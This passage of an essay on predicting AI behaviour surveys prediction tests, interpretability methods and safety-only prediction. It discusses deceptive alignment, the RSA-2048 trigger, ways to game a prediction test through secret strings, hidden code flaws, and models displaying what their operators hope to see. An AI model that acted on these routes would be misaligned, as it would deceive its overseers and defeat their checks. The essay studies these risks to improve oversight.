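3. Running $T$ affects nobody, so the new program does harm if and only if $T$ stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ stops.
5. This works for every $T$ and $I$, so the checker solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

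Jenner's reply doesn't answer this argument, because whether a program will harm people is already a coarse yes-or-no question. It works better against the argument from irreducibility, which concerns predicting every step. It also helps with the complexity gap, since whether a chess program will win may be a far simpler function than which moves it will make, and a short explanation might be enough to predict the result exactly.

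The undecidability theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. People may still be able to settle the question for a particular program, or use a checker that blocks whatever it can't prove safe. Such a checker would stop some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs this way, for instance in train scheduling, but they think the method is no use for a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the whole world to be worth building. That may be right, but it is a practical judgement that doesn't follow from the theorem.

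The general result does not rule out solving particular cases, as their own example shows. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple kind of computer that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No procedure can identify all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that even for machines with five internal states the answer was unknown, because nobody could prove that about 40 irregular ones would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state machine, which had taken decades even though the programs would fit on a postcard.

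A language model that must stop after a set number of tokens doesn't raise the halting problem. Anyone with a large enough computer can find out what it will write by running it. Predicting the text's effects on the world is hard, but for much the same reasons that it is hard to predict the effects of a letter or a speech.

### Whether failed rules show that no rules exist

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from the history of AI. In the 1980s the leading approach was the expert system, for which programmers interviewed experts and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. Cheng reasons about large language models (LLMs) like this:

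1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that described its behaviour on every input.
3. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But history shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3, the term means any set of readable rules, including ones nobody has thought of. The history in step 4 covers only the rules people wrote, largely from what experts could put into words. The failure of those rules doesn't show that every possible set would fail.

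The model's parameters, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already an adequate set of rules. Each instruction is readable, but there are far too many of them. Cheng could reply that "human-readable" means short enough for a person to take in. But step 4 would then require showing that no short set of rules would be adequate, and Rao's theorem is a better basis for that than the fate of expert systems.

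AI Frontiers quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2018 that if there were simple rules for telling whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Capable people failed for decades to find such rules, which makes it unlikely that a page of them would be enough. Their failure is weaker evidence against a thousand pages of rules, or against rules that use concepts nobody has yet.

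Even a sound version of the proof would not prove the claim in Cheng's title. It would show that the rules miss some of a model's abilities, but not that they miss all the valuable ones. Correctly adding up an invoice, for example, is both useful and easy to explain, and Cheng grants that expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields. Cheng also thinks interpretability research is worthwhile for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

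Cheng says rules fail because language is discrete, while a network's parameters vary continuously. This can't be the only reason, because networks run on digital computers, and a small network that Wolfram tested still worked after he rounded its parameters to a limited set of values.

A better example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. Each of his cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the wear on the blade, the gap between the bones and much else. No manual could cover all the combinations, so an apprentice has to learn by practice. After enough practice, the apprentice would often know where Cook Ding was about to cut. If people could get to know a model through practice too, they could predict many of its outputs without being able to state any rules.

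## The view that prediction should remain a strict requirement

Supporters of a strict requirement think developers should redesign or withhold a model that people can't predict, because a standard relaxed to fit whatever developers build wouldn't rule out any model. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) remarks that people in machine learning have come to see it as normal to deploy powerful systems without understanding them, and that this isn't normal in any other industry. Hubinger wanted developers to demonstrate that they understand their models, with stricter demands for more capable ones, but didn't know what would count as a demonstration.

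### Predicting a model's probabilities

Later that year Alex Turner (2023), in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, proposed a test. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and developers would have to predict those probabilities:

1. A government gives the developers a few hundred varied prompts, new for each attempt.
2. Without running the model, the developers write down the probabilities of the next token. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", they might give "unlocked" 4% and "achieved" 1.5%.
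3. They may get help from other AI systems, but only from ones they can predict by the same test.
4. They pass if their average error is within a fixed tolerance.

The test measures errors on a logarithmic scale. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.04 and the developers predicted 0.02, the error is

$|\ln 0.04 - \ln 0.02| = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$

Predicting 0.2 when the true value is 0.4 has the same error as predicting 0.00002 when it is 0.00004, because only the ratio matters. This would make the test very hard if it covered every unlikely token, and Turner suggests that it might cover only the most probable ones. He doesn't say how much error should be allowed. He would allow extra weight for important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an autonomous agent.

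This requirement is much stricter than the forward simulation tests that Hase and Bansal ran, in which people chose between two labels. Turner thought that developers who could predict a model in such detail would probably have to understand it. The requirement would also give them a commercial reason to build predictable models and to pay for research into how models work. And if a company said it had only slightly modified an approved model, it could prove this by predicting the new version's behavior.

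One objection is that nobody needs a model they can simulate by hand. Turner replied that the developers would laboriously predict a few hundred tokens to get permission to generate millions.

Turner wasn't sure that anyone could pass the test. He thought even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters was probably out of reach without serious effort and a solution to superposition, the tendency of networks to store many concepts in overlapping sets of units. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 16,000 times larger. Turner imagined someone complaining that the test would stop all new frontier models for a long time, and answered "Good", although he also worried that the wait might be too long. A regulator could start with a loose tolerance and tighten it. But he thought the test would be far too easy if developers only had to predict which algorithm a model would write in a coding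 task.

GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* suggests a milder test, in which evaluators see a model's results on one set of tests and predict its results on another. The accuracy of their predictions would help people judge how far to trust the first set.

### Whether passing would require understanding

Hubinger objected in a comment on Turner's proposal, quoting his own earlier post. He argued that a developer could predict a model without understanding it. Language models learn largely by predicting text from the web, so the best way to predict one might be to get very good at predicting web text. The developer could also train a similar model and watch what it did.

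He also doubted that skill at predicting testable cases would carry over to the cases that matter, such as whether a model will turn on its developers once it can get away with it. His example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A model could behave well unless its input contained the number's factors, so no tester could write the prompt that would reveal its bad behavior.

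Turner mostly disagreed. He accepted that developers could partly predict a model from text statistics, but expected that they would need knowledge of the model itself to make their errors very small. The rule about helpers already excluded help from a similar model, unless the developers could predict that model too. He also didn't think training would plausibly produce the RSA-2048 behaviour, though Hubinger hadn't meant it to be realistic.

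Hubinger's next comment gave a harder case. Suppose a superintelligent model predicts web text only because doing so serves some goal of its own, and does it so well that its developers can treat it as a perfect predictor of text. The developers build the best text predictor they can within the rules, use it to predict the model, and pass. They have learned nothing about the goal, and their predictions will fail as soon as the model has a good opportunity to act against them.

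Turner replied that before developers had a finished superintelligence, they would have predicted smaller models, and then this one throughout its training. He also suspected that a model's exact probabilities reveal something about how it computes them, though he didn't know how much. But different algorithms could give the same probabilities to within the tolerance, and he agreed that 200 prompts might not be enough to tell them apart.

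In June 2023 he conceded that passing the test was not enough to show that a model was safe to deploy. By then he thought governments should probably ban powerful models indefinitely and consider the test as one tool among several. He also suggested a variant in which developers predict what a model will do after someone alters its internals, for instance by switching off one component. Developers couldn't make those predictions from web-text statistics alone.

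Hubinger seems to be right that passing the test isn't sufficient, and it may not be necessary either. The calculator's owner would fail such an exact test, and a language model's probabilities may depend on many details that don't affect whether it is safe.

Other commenters looked for ways to cheat:

- A developer could train the model to be very simple unless the prompt began with a secret string. The commenter compared this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Turner found this one concerning.
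- A developer could push the model during training towards bigram statistics, which record how often one word follows another, and then predict it from a table of them. He thought this would hurt the model's performance too much to be worthwhile.
- A developer could tune the model to be predictable on the kinds of prompt the test uses, and leave it unpredictable elsewhere.
- A developer could treat each matrix multiplication inside the model as a separate helper, since each is easy to predict, and chain them together. He wasn't worried by this, and suggested elsewhere in the discussion that developers should have to predict combinations of helpers as well as single ones.

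Averaging can also hide one terrible prediction, and Hubinger wanted any test of understanding to give guarantees about the worst case. Suppose that on one prompt the model gives a 50% probability to a command that deletes the user's files, and the developers predicted 0.05%. Their prediction is off by a factor of 1,000, or about 6.9 in natural log, but this adds only about 0.035 to the average error over 200 prompts.

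One commenter noted that the rule as written would let a company release a harmful model if the company had correctly predicted the harm. Turner agreed that the test covered only predictability, so other rules would have to cover safety.

He withdrew the proposal in March 2024. He no longer believed that pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) would produce deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because that serves some other goal. He therefore no longer thought that pretraining large models was inherently dangerous. That danger had been his main reason for wanting the test, but his change of mind doesn't affect whether the test measures understanding. People who still worry about deceptive models have more reason to want a strict test, but Hubinger's argument suggests that this one would miss those models.

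Hubinger had no adequate alternative test. One idea was to see whether developers could fix a particular failure by removing training data, without adding any. Another was to require an exact explanation of every failure after it happened, which he thought might be enough if AI progress were slow and the failures were recoverable.

### Building models that people can follow

Developers who want to meet a strict standard can also change the model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation would sometimes mislead people.

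Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants in American courts will reoffend and can use more than a hundred facts about each person. Rudin and her colleagues found a list of three rules that was about as accurate and that anyone can simulate in a few seconds. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

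Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs just as well. Interpretable models often do perform as well when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and prior arrests. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can write a computer program or answer a legal question, so for language tasks the choice is between capable models and simpler ones that do less.

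Recent attempts to narrow that gap mostly start with sparse networks. In an ordinary network, nearly every unit connects to many others, and most units respond to several unrelated things. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI to write Python code with most of their parameters forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

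One task was to close a list with the right number of brackets, one for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues worked out how the model did it:

1. A few channels detect each opening bracket.
2. One part of the network averages this signal over all the text so far, and uses the average as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
3. Another part compares the average with a threshold. Above it, the model writes two closing brackets, and below it, one.

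Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two in ten tokens average 0.2, but two in a hundred average only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a nested list with a single bracket if the list was long enough, and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with two. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

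Supporters of the strict view want predictions like this one. It came from knowledge of the model's mechanism, as Kepler's knowledge of Mars came from an orbit, and nobody had to see the model fail first. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing the task.

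Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers struggled to get beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models. They would like to build and study sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

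Even sparse models remain mostly unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed nonzero parameters one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each parameter mattered, and the parameter passed only if its rule also worked on new text. About 15% of the sampled parameters passed in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The sparse models did much better, but at least 85% of their nonzero parameters still lack a reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a parameter matters, not what it does.

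*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead. The model has five layers and learned from children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time, but only eight can be active for any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. A circuit of eleven neurons, including one that responds to hunger, was enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Reversing that neuron's signal made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across 15 more prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

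This looks much less resource-intensive than sparse parameters. An ordinary model with feed-forward layers an eighth as wide predicted the stories equally well, and going from 64 active neurons to eight would require only about 2.3 times the width. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that very sparse models may not have to perform worse, but their evidence comes from a model with about 21 million feed-forward parameters and a small child's vocabulary. They also found each circuit by testing which neurons mattered for an output they had already seen. To predict a new output this way, a person would have to know in advance which dozen of 40,960 neurons would matter.

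Guide Labs has tried something similar with a far larger model. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the eight-billion-parameter model as the first that can trace any token it writes to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In the paper's smaller experiments, the performance lost to interpretability did not grow with model size.

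However, Steerling-8B is readable only near the end of its computation. An ordinary transformer processes the text, then a concept module splits the result into labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The scores for the next token are an exact sum of these contributions, so a person can see how much each concept added. The module makes up 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect that to fall below 1% in a frontier model. The rest of the model determines which concepts become active, and nobody can follow how it does so. A person might learn from the module why the model wrote a word without being able to predict the next one. None of the four measures of interpretability that improved with scale tests whether people can predict outputs.

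A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to produce labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because changing a concept's strength does change the output. But a number labelled "medicine" could still carry information about something else.

### What a strict standard gives up

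Turner's test shows how strict prediction limits superhuman ability. Suppose that a passage of real text continues with a certain token. A common way to score a guess is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guesser gave to that token, and a lower score is better. Developers who could predict the model's probabilities could use them as their own guesses about the text, and their score would be worse than the model's by no more than their average error. So, for errors on the tokens that actually come next,

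$\text{average error} \geq \text{developers' best score} - \text{model's score}$

The tolerance therefore limits how much a model can outperform its developers and their approved helpers at predicting text. Turner notes that language models already seem much better at this than people. A tight tolerance would rule them out, but one loose enough to allow them might also allow models that nobody understands.

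A model could still meet a strict standard if it is only faster than people, or if it uses a simple rule people can learn. But Gao and colleagues' sparse models are far from superhuman, and the researchers concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

For now, people who hold the strict view must therefore accept doing without the most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. Some of Turner's commenters thought no government would agree to this, because a country that gave up powerful AI could end up powerless against one that didn't. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would hold, but it isn't evidence that unpredictable models are safe.

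Requiring prediction is hardest to justify where people can check the output without predicting it. If a model produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a computer could verify every line, and the proof would be no more reliable if someone had predicted it. The requirement is easier to justify for an agent whose actions take effect before anyone can review them. In a case like COMPAS, where three rules do about as well as the black box, a court would lose almost no accuracy by insisting on the rules.

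## The view that partial prediction is enough

People who want to keep the most capable models can still keep a prediction test if they ask for less than the exact output. Write $f$ for the model and $f(x)$ for its output on an input $x$. A strict test asks for $f(x)$ on any input, and there are three ways to weaken it:

- Restrict the inputs to a neighbourhood of one case. A bank employee predicts a loan model's decisions only for one applicant and for others much like her.
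- Restrict attention to one component. If the model works in steps, so that $f(x) = f_n(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$, a researcher predicts what a single step $f_i$ will do.
- Predict only a property of the output, $g(f(x))$, where $g$ might sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable.

The calculator's owner, who knows the rough size of a result but not its digits, predicts a property of the result. Pelrine combined two of the weakenings when he beat KataGo, by considering only positions with a ring of stones and predicting only that KataGo would fail to save the ring in time.

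### Predicting the model near one case

A loan applicant whom a bank has refused wants to know whether she would have got the loan with less debt. That depends only on how the bank's model treats inputs close to hers, so she doesn't need to understand the whole model. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates that a simple stand-in for a model can be more accurate near one case than it could be everywhere, or just as accurate and simpler. Rao's theorem rules out short explanations of a complex model only if they must be right about every input, so short explanations that are right near a given case may still exist.

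The best-known method of this kind is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. For a model that classifies texts, it works like this:

1. Make many variations of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Variations closer to the original text count for more.
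4. Show the person the few words with the most influence, and their weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $h$ that minimises

$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - h(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(h)$

Here each $z$ is a variation of the original text $x$, $\pi_x(z)$ is how close $z$ is to $x$, and $\Omega(h)$ is a complexity penalty, which in practice caps the number of words.

LIME can reveal faults that don't show up in a classifier's test score. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. Anyone who had seen the explanation could predict that the classifier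 would do badly on posts from other sources.

The trouble starts when people use the explanation outside its region. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) gives a small example in which the model has two inputs:

$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 \leq 0 \end{cases}$

When $x_2$ is 2, a small increase in it raises the output at a rate of 8 if $x_1$ is positive, and lowers it at a rate of 4 otherwise. If $x_1$ is just below zero, the correct rate is −4, but a straight-line fit that draws about equally on both sides of the border at $x_1 = 0$ averages the two rates to about +2. In the paper's experiment, the fit gave $x_2$ a positive weight whenever $x_1$ was between −0.4 and 0, so a person who trusted it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The weights alone don't show where the border is.

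In a review that calls a film "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, which is right for that sentence. A reader who assumed that "not" also has a positive effect in "not good" would be wrong, because its effect there is negative.

Two years later the same researchers proposed a method that makes the region explicit. An anchor, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it, is a rule that is nearly enough to fix the model's output on its own. For the film review the rule is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". A rule $A$ that holds for the original input $x$ is an anchor if

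$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\big) \geq 0.95$

where $z$ is a random variation of the input. Where the rule doesn't hold, the anchor implies nothing and the person should say so. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats LIME and anchors as the two basic designs, a local sum and a local rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs on new cases and could answer "I don't know". One model guessed from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Multiplying the share of cases that students answered by their accuracy on those cases gives roughly these results:

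| What the students had seen | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| One LIME explanation as well | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| One anchor as well | 43% | 0% | 57% |

The students with an anchor made no more correct predictions than students with no explanation. The anchor helped them recognize when not to answer, but a forward simulation test that requires an answer to every question would not measure that benefit. LIME users made more correct predictions, but on more than a quarter of the cases they felt confident enough to answer and were wrong.

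The advantage of anchors over LIME varied. After a second explanation, anchor users' accuracy on the cases they answered fell to 87%, slightly below the LIME users' 90%. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, users were about 98% accurate after one explanation of either kind. On one set of questions about a picture, anchor users were right 93% of the time and LIME users 58%. Students with no explanation did better than the LIME users on those questions.

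Anchors achieve their accuracy by covering few cases. In one case the income model's prediction was close to evenly split, and the anchor needed nine of the twelve facts about the person, so it applied to almost no one else. The 95% guarantee also holds only for the kind of variation the researchers generate. A model that deletes files when its input contains a secret code could satisfy every anchor, because random variations would almost never contain the code.

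Mathematics also limits what explanations like these can guarantee. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model might be to a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set could fit random labels. LIME roughly estimates the model's slope at one point, which isn't informative to someone who knows only that the model is smooth, because two smooth curves can have the same height and slope at that point and be very different elsewhere. Anchors are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can obey the anchor's rule in 95% of a region and do anything in the rest.

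An explanation becomes informative if people also know that the model is simple in some way, for example that a decision tree is shallow or that a curve doesn't bend much. It also becomes informative if whoever supplies it guarantees that it holds across a whole region instead of at a single point. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must already be simple, which would make it hard to understand a superhuman model one neighbourhood at a time.

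These are worst-case results, and real models aren't arbitrary functions. The students did learn something from anchors. But an applicant who gets an explanation from the bank can't tell whether it holds for anyone else unless the bank has checked similar cases and says so.

### Predicting one part of the model

Large models compute too much for one person to follow, but supporters of studying a model by its components hope that researchers could divide the work. Engineers do this with airliners: each understands only part of the plane, and together they can predict how it will fly. Researchers might not even need to understand every component. In Jenner's imagined example, finding the one computation that checks whether a model is still in training was enough to expose a danger.

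An airliner's designers chose the parts so that they would affect each other in few and known ways, though. Nobody chose the parts of a neural network, and small errors in predicting each of them can add up. Suppose that a model works in 100 steps and that researchers predict each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that they predict every step correctly is

$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$

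To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, they would need to be right about each step 99.95% of the time.

The 37% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If all the errors fell on the same inputs, the researchers would be right about the whole chain 99% of the time, and if no two fell on the same input, they would never be right. Some errors also make no difference to the predicted output, while others give the researchers the wrong starting point for the next step, possibly one they have never studied. So 37% is an illustration rather than an estimate for any real model, but it shows that researchers can't infer how well they predict the whole chain from their accuracy on each step alone.

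Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic measured something close to this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced the feed-forward parts of an 18-layer language model with substitutes built from units that people can more easily interpret, then checked whether the altered model's most likely next token was the same as the original's. With their largest set of substitutes, it was the same on 50% of prompts. The figure for ordinary text would probably be higher, because they had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or gave its top token a very high probability. For comparison, 17 replacements that each independently preserved the answer 96% of the time would also give 50%.

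Ameisen and colleagues note that errors can compound from layer to layer, so they build a separate version for each prompt. They add a correction at every point where the substitutes differ from the original, and they freeze the parts of the model that control which earlier words it draws on. The result matches the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt. They compare it to approximating a curve by its tangent, which is accurate at one point and less accurate farther away. So predicting by components is again limited to predicting near one case. Even for a single prompt, a trimmed diagram of the computation often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections.

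Researchers can understand what every part of a model is for and still be unable to guarantee much about the whole. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny one-layer models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models give more attention to larger numbers and then copy whichever number gets the most attention. The models were right 99.9% of the time, and Gross and colleagues then tried to prove that accuracy mathematically.

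Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs gave a complete proof of the model's accuracy, but took about 140 trillion operations. A proof that treated the model as three separate parts took about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Relying more heavily on an understanding of the parts reduced this to about two million operations, but guaranteed just 70%, and some short proofs guaranteed less than 0.001%. The parts contained leftover numbers that didn't fit the explanation. These hardly mattered in practice, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way.

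Someone who only wants to predict the model's usual output can ignore what the explanation leaves out and will nearly always be right, but this isn't enough to rule out a rare disaster. These models also have only one layer and perform a task that a child could do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that such work has so far only partially explained processes that are simpler than the high-level abilities that make language models interesting.

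Parts can also be perfectly predictable without making the whole predictable. In rule 110, one of the cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld studied, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so anyone can work it out from a list of eight cases. But nobody knows a general way to predict the row after a million steps without working through them.

### Predicting only whether the model will behave safely

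Supporters of partial prediction would accept that a superhuman model's answers will surprise people, provided that people could predict whether it will deceive them, seek access that nobody gave it, or refuse correction. An employer who hires an accountant more skilled than herself is in a similar position. She can't predict what will be in the tax return, but she can be confident that the accountant won't steal from her, which is what she needs to know before handing over the company's bank details.

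Of the three weakenings, this seems to me the most promising.

Vinge's principle doesn't rule out this kind of partial prediction, because a person can know that a chess program won't cheat without being able to play as well as it does. Vingean uncertainty leaves people confident that a capable system will succeed, whereas this kind of prediction makes them confident about what the system won't do along the way.

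The list of properties can also be short. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes strategies that would help a capable system with almost any goal. The system could usually pursue its goal better if it avoided being switched off, got more computers, and hid plans that people might interfere with. A person who could predict whether a model will resist correction, gain access or deceive would therefore have warning of many dangers without knowing the model's ultimate goal.

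The philosopher of science Henk de Regt offers a reason to count this kind of prediction as understanding. On his criterion, a theory $T$ is intelligible to scientists if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". An engineer meets this criterion if they can see that a longer bridge will sag more before working out by how much. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt argues that understanding something consists in being able to use a theory to predict its behaviour, and that the theory may be idealised or even fictional.

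Astrophysicists already depend on this kind of understanding, according to *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026). In one simulation of a black hole tearing a star apart, a bubble of gas formed around the remains. Its surface was at the right temperature to give off visible and ultraviolet light, which would explain signals that had puzzled astronomers. Astronomers could not redo the simulation by hand, but they can understand its result by seeing why a bubble should form and why it should give off that light.

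Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a good example from AI. Once they knew that the model averaged over the text, they could predict, without doing any of the model's arithmetic, that long lists would cause mistakes.

De Regt and colleagues describe the criterion as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and as suited mainly to quantitative theories. Whether a theory meets the criterion also depends on who is using it, so a theory of a model might be intelligible to the researchers who built it but useless to a judge.

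Correct predictions alone don't meet the criterion. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment in particle physics and every chemical reaction. Scientists would be delighted to have it but still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. By the same reasoning, a device that flashed red whenever a model was about to deceive someone would be extremely useful, but its owner might understand nothing about the model.

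It is also not enough for a theory to be easy to use. A critic reviewing *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. "The model is honest" is such a theory. Its consequences are obvious, and it would fit every observation of a deceptive model that had so far behaved well.

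### When a yes-or-no question is no easier

Predicting one property of an output is not always much easier than predicting the whole output. Suppose an output is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 letters. The answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions, one for each bit, would determine it completely. If nobody can predict the whole output even with time to answer every question, there must be at least one question that nobody can answer.

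Some safety questions are hard in this way, such as whether a program that a model has written hides a flaw. A program with 100 on/off settings might destroy its data for exactly one combination of them. There are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, and testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Reading the code is often quicker, but a programmer who wanted to hide the flaw could store the dangerous combination only in scrambled form. A reader would then see a comparison with a meaningless number and couldn't tell which combination triggers the flaw.

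Someone who had to predict the flaw before the model wrote anything would have even less information than this reader, who has the program.

Supporters can answer that the employer doesn't audit every line of the accounts. If people knew that a model had no tendency to plant flaws, they could predict that the program contains no deliberate one, however long it is. This is a fair reply, but people would then have to establish what the model tends to do, which is also difficult. The employer is confident because she has spent her life dealing with other people, most of whom want roughly what she wants and fear prison. Nobody has comparable experience with superhuman models. Knowing that a model doesn't plant flaws also wouldn't rule out flaws that it introduces by mistake.

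The choice of property also matters. If "acceptable" means "correct", Vinge's principle applies again, because anyone who sees a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and can reliably tell whether it is correct knows the right answer, and so is at least as good at the task as the model. But people could in principle predict a model's honesty even about questions they can't answer themselves, because a model lies if its output conflicts with what it has worked out internally, whether or not that is true. They couldn't do this by comparing its outputs with the facts.

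A high score for predicting a property can also mean very little. If a model deceives someone in one case in 10,000, a person who always predicts that it won't will be right 99.99% of the time.

### Naming the dangers in advance

Partial prediction requires people to choose in advance which properties to predict. Arbital warns that if people rule out particular strategies, a capable system may turn to the nearest one they forgot. For instance, a system barred from copying itself to an outside server might do the same harm by persuading an employee to carry its files out on a disk.

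A broader property, such as "seeks access that nobody gave it", covers both strategies but is harder to apply. An agent with permission to fix a database may read the passwords stored in it, and reasonable people could disagree about whether its permission extended that far. Deception is even harder to define, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one fact that would have changed the reader's mind. Narrow properties are easy to check, but any list of them will be incomplete, and broadening them to cover more leaves more to judgement.

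The list is also less useful if the model can infer what is on it. Arbital notes that a system that could model people well might work out which properties its operators hope to see and deliberately display them. Its good behaviour would then be evidence of what it had learned about the operators, but only weak evidence of how it would act when unobserved.

### Recognising danger in work beyond human judgement

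Even a perfect list of properties doesn't help if people can't tell when a model's work has one of them. Arbital calls the extreme case strong cognitive uncontainability. A system is cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of everything it might do. *Strong uncontainability* defines a system as strongly uncontainable if people could hear its exact strategy and still not expect the strategy to work, because it relies on facts they don't know.

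The standard example is the air conditioner, which medieval people wouldn't have recognised from a sketch. It works better than they would have expected, but people could fail to recognise a harmful plan for the same reason. Some cooling machines contain poisonous ammonia. A 10th-century inspector might have checked the blueprint carefully for blades and open flames, found none, and approved a machine that could kill everyone in the house if a pipe leaked.

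How far this applies to superhuman models depends on the subject. *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as an example of a field where people know the rules well enough to set limits. However clever a system is, it shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology is the opposite case, because it is complicated, poorly understood, and full of weaknesses that surprised people when others first exploited them. This is a problem for safety-only prediction, since deception works through human psychology.

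People already misjudge some work by current models. Chandra and colleagues' evaluators, for example, first marked correct physics answers by GPT-6 Astra wrong. They could correct the mistake because a calculation has a definite answer that people can recheck. People can't check a business strategy or a plan for reorganising a hospital in the same way, at least not for years.

Strong uncontainability may not be permanent, because by definition it lasts only until people learn the missing facts. A short course in physics would have let the 10th-century inspector understand the air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether there are useful subjects that people could not understand even after an explanation, as a chimpanzee presumably could not understand air conditioning.

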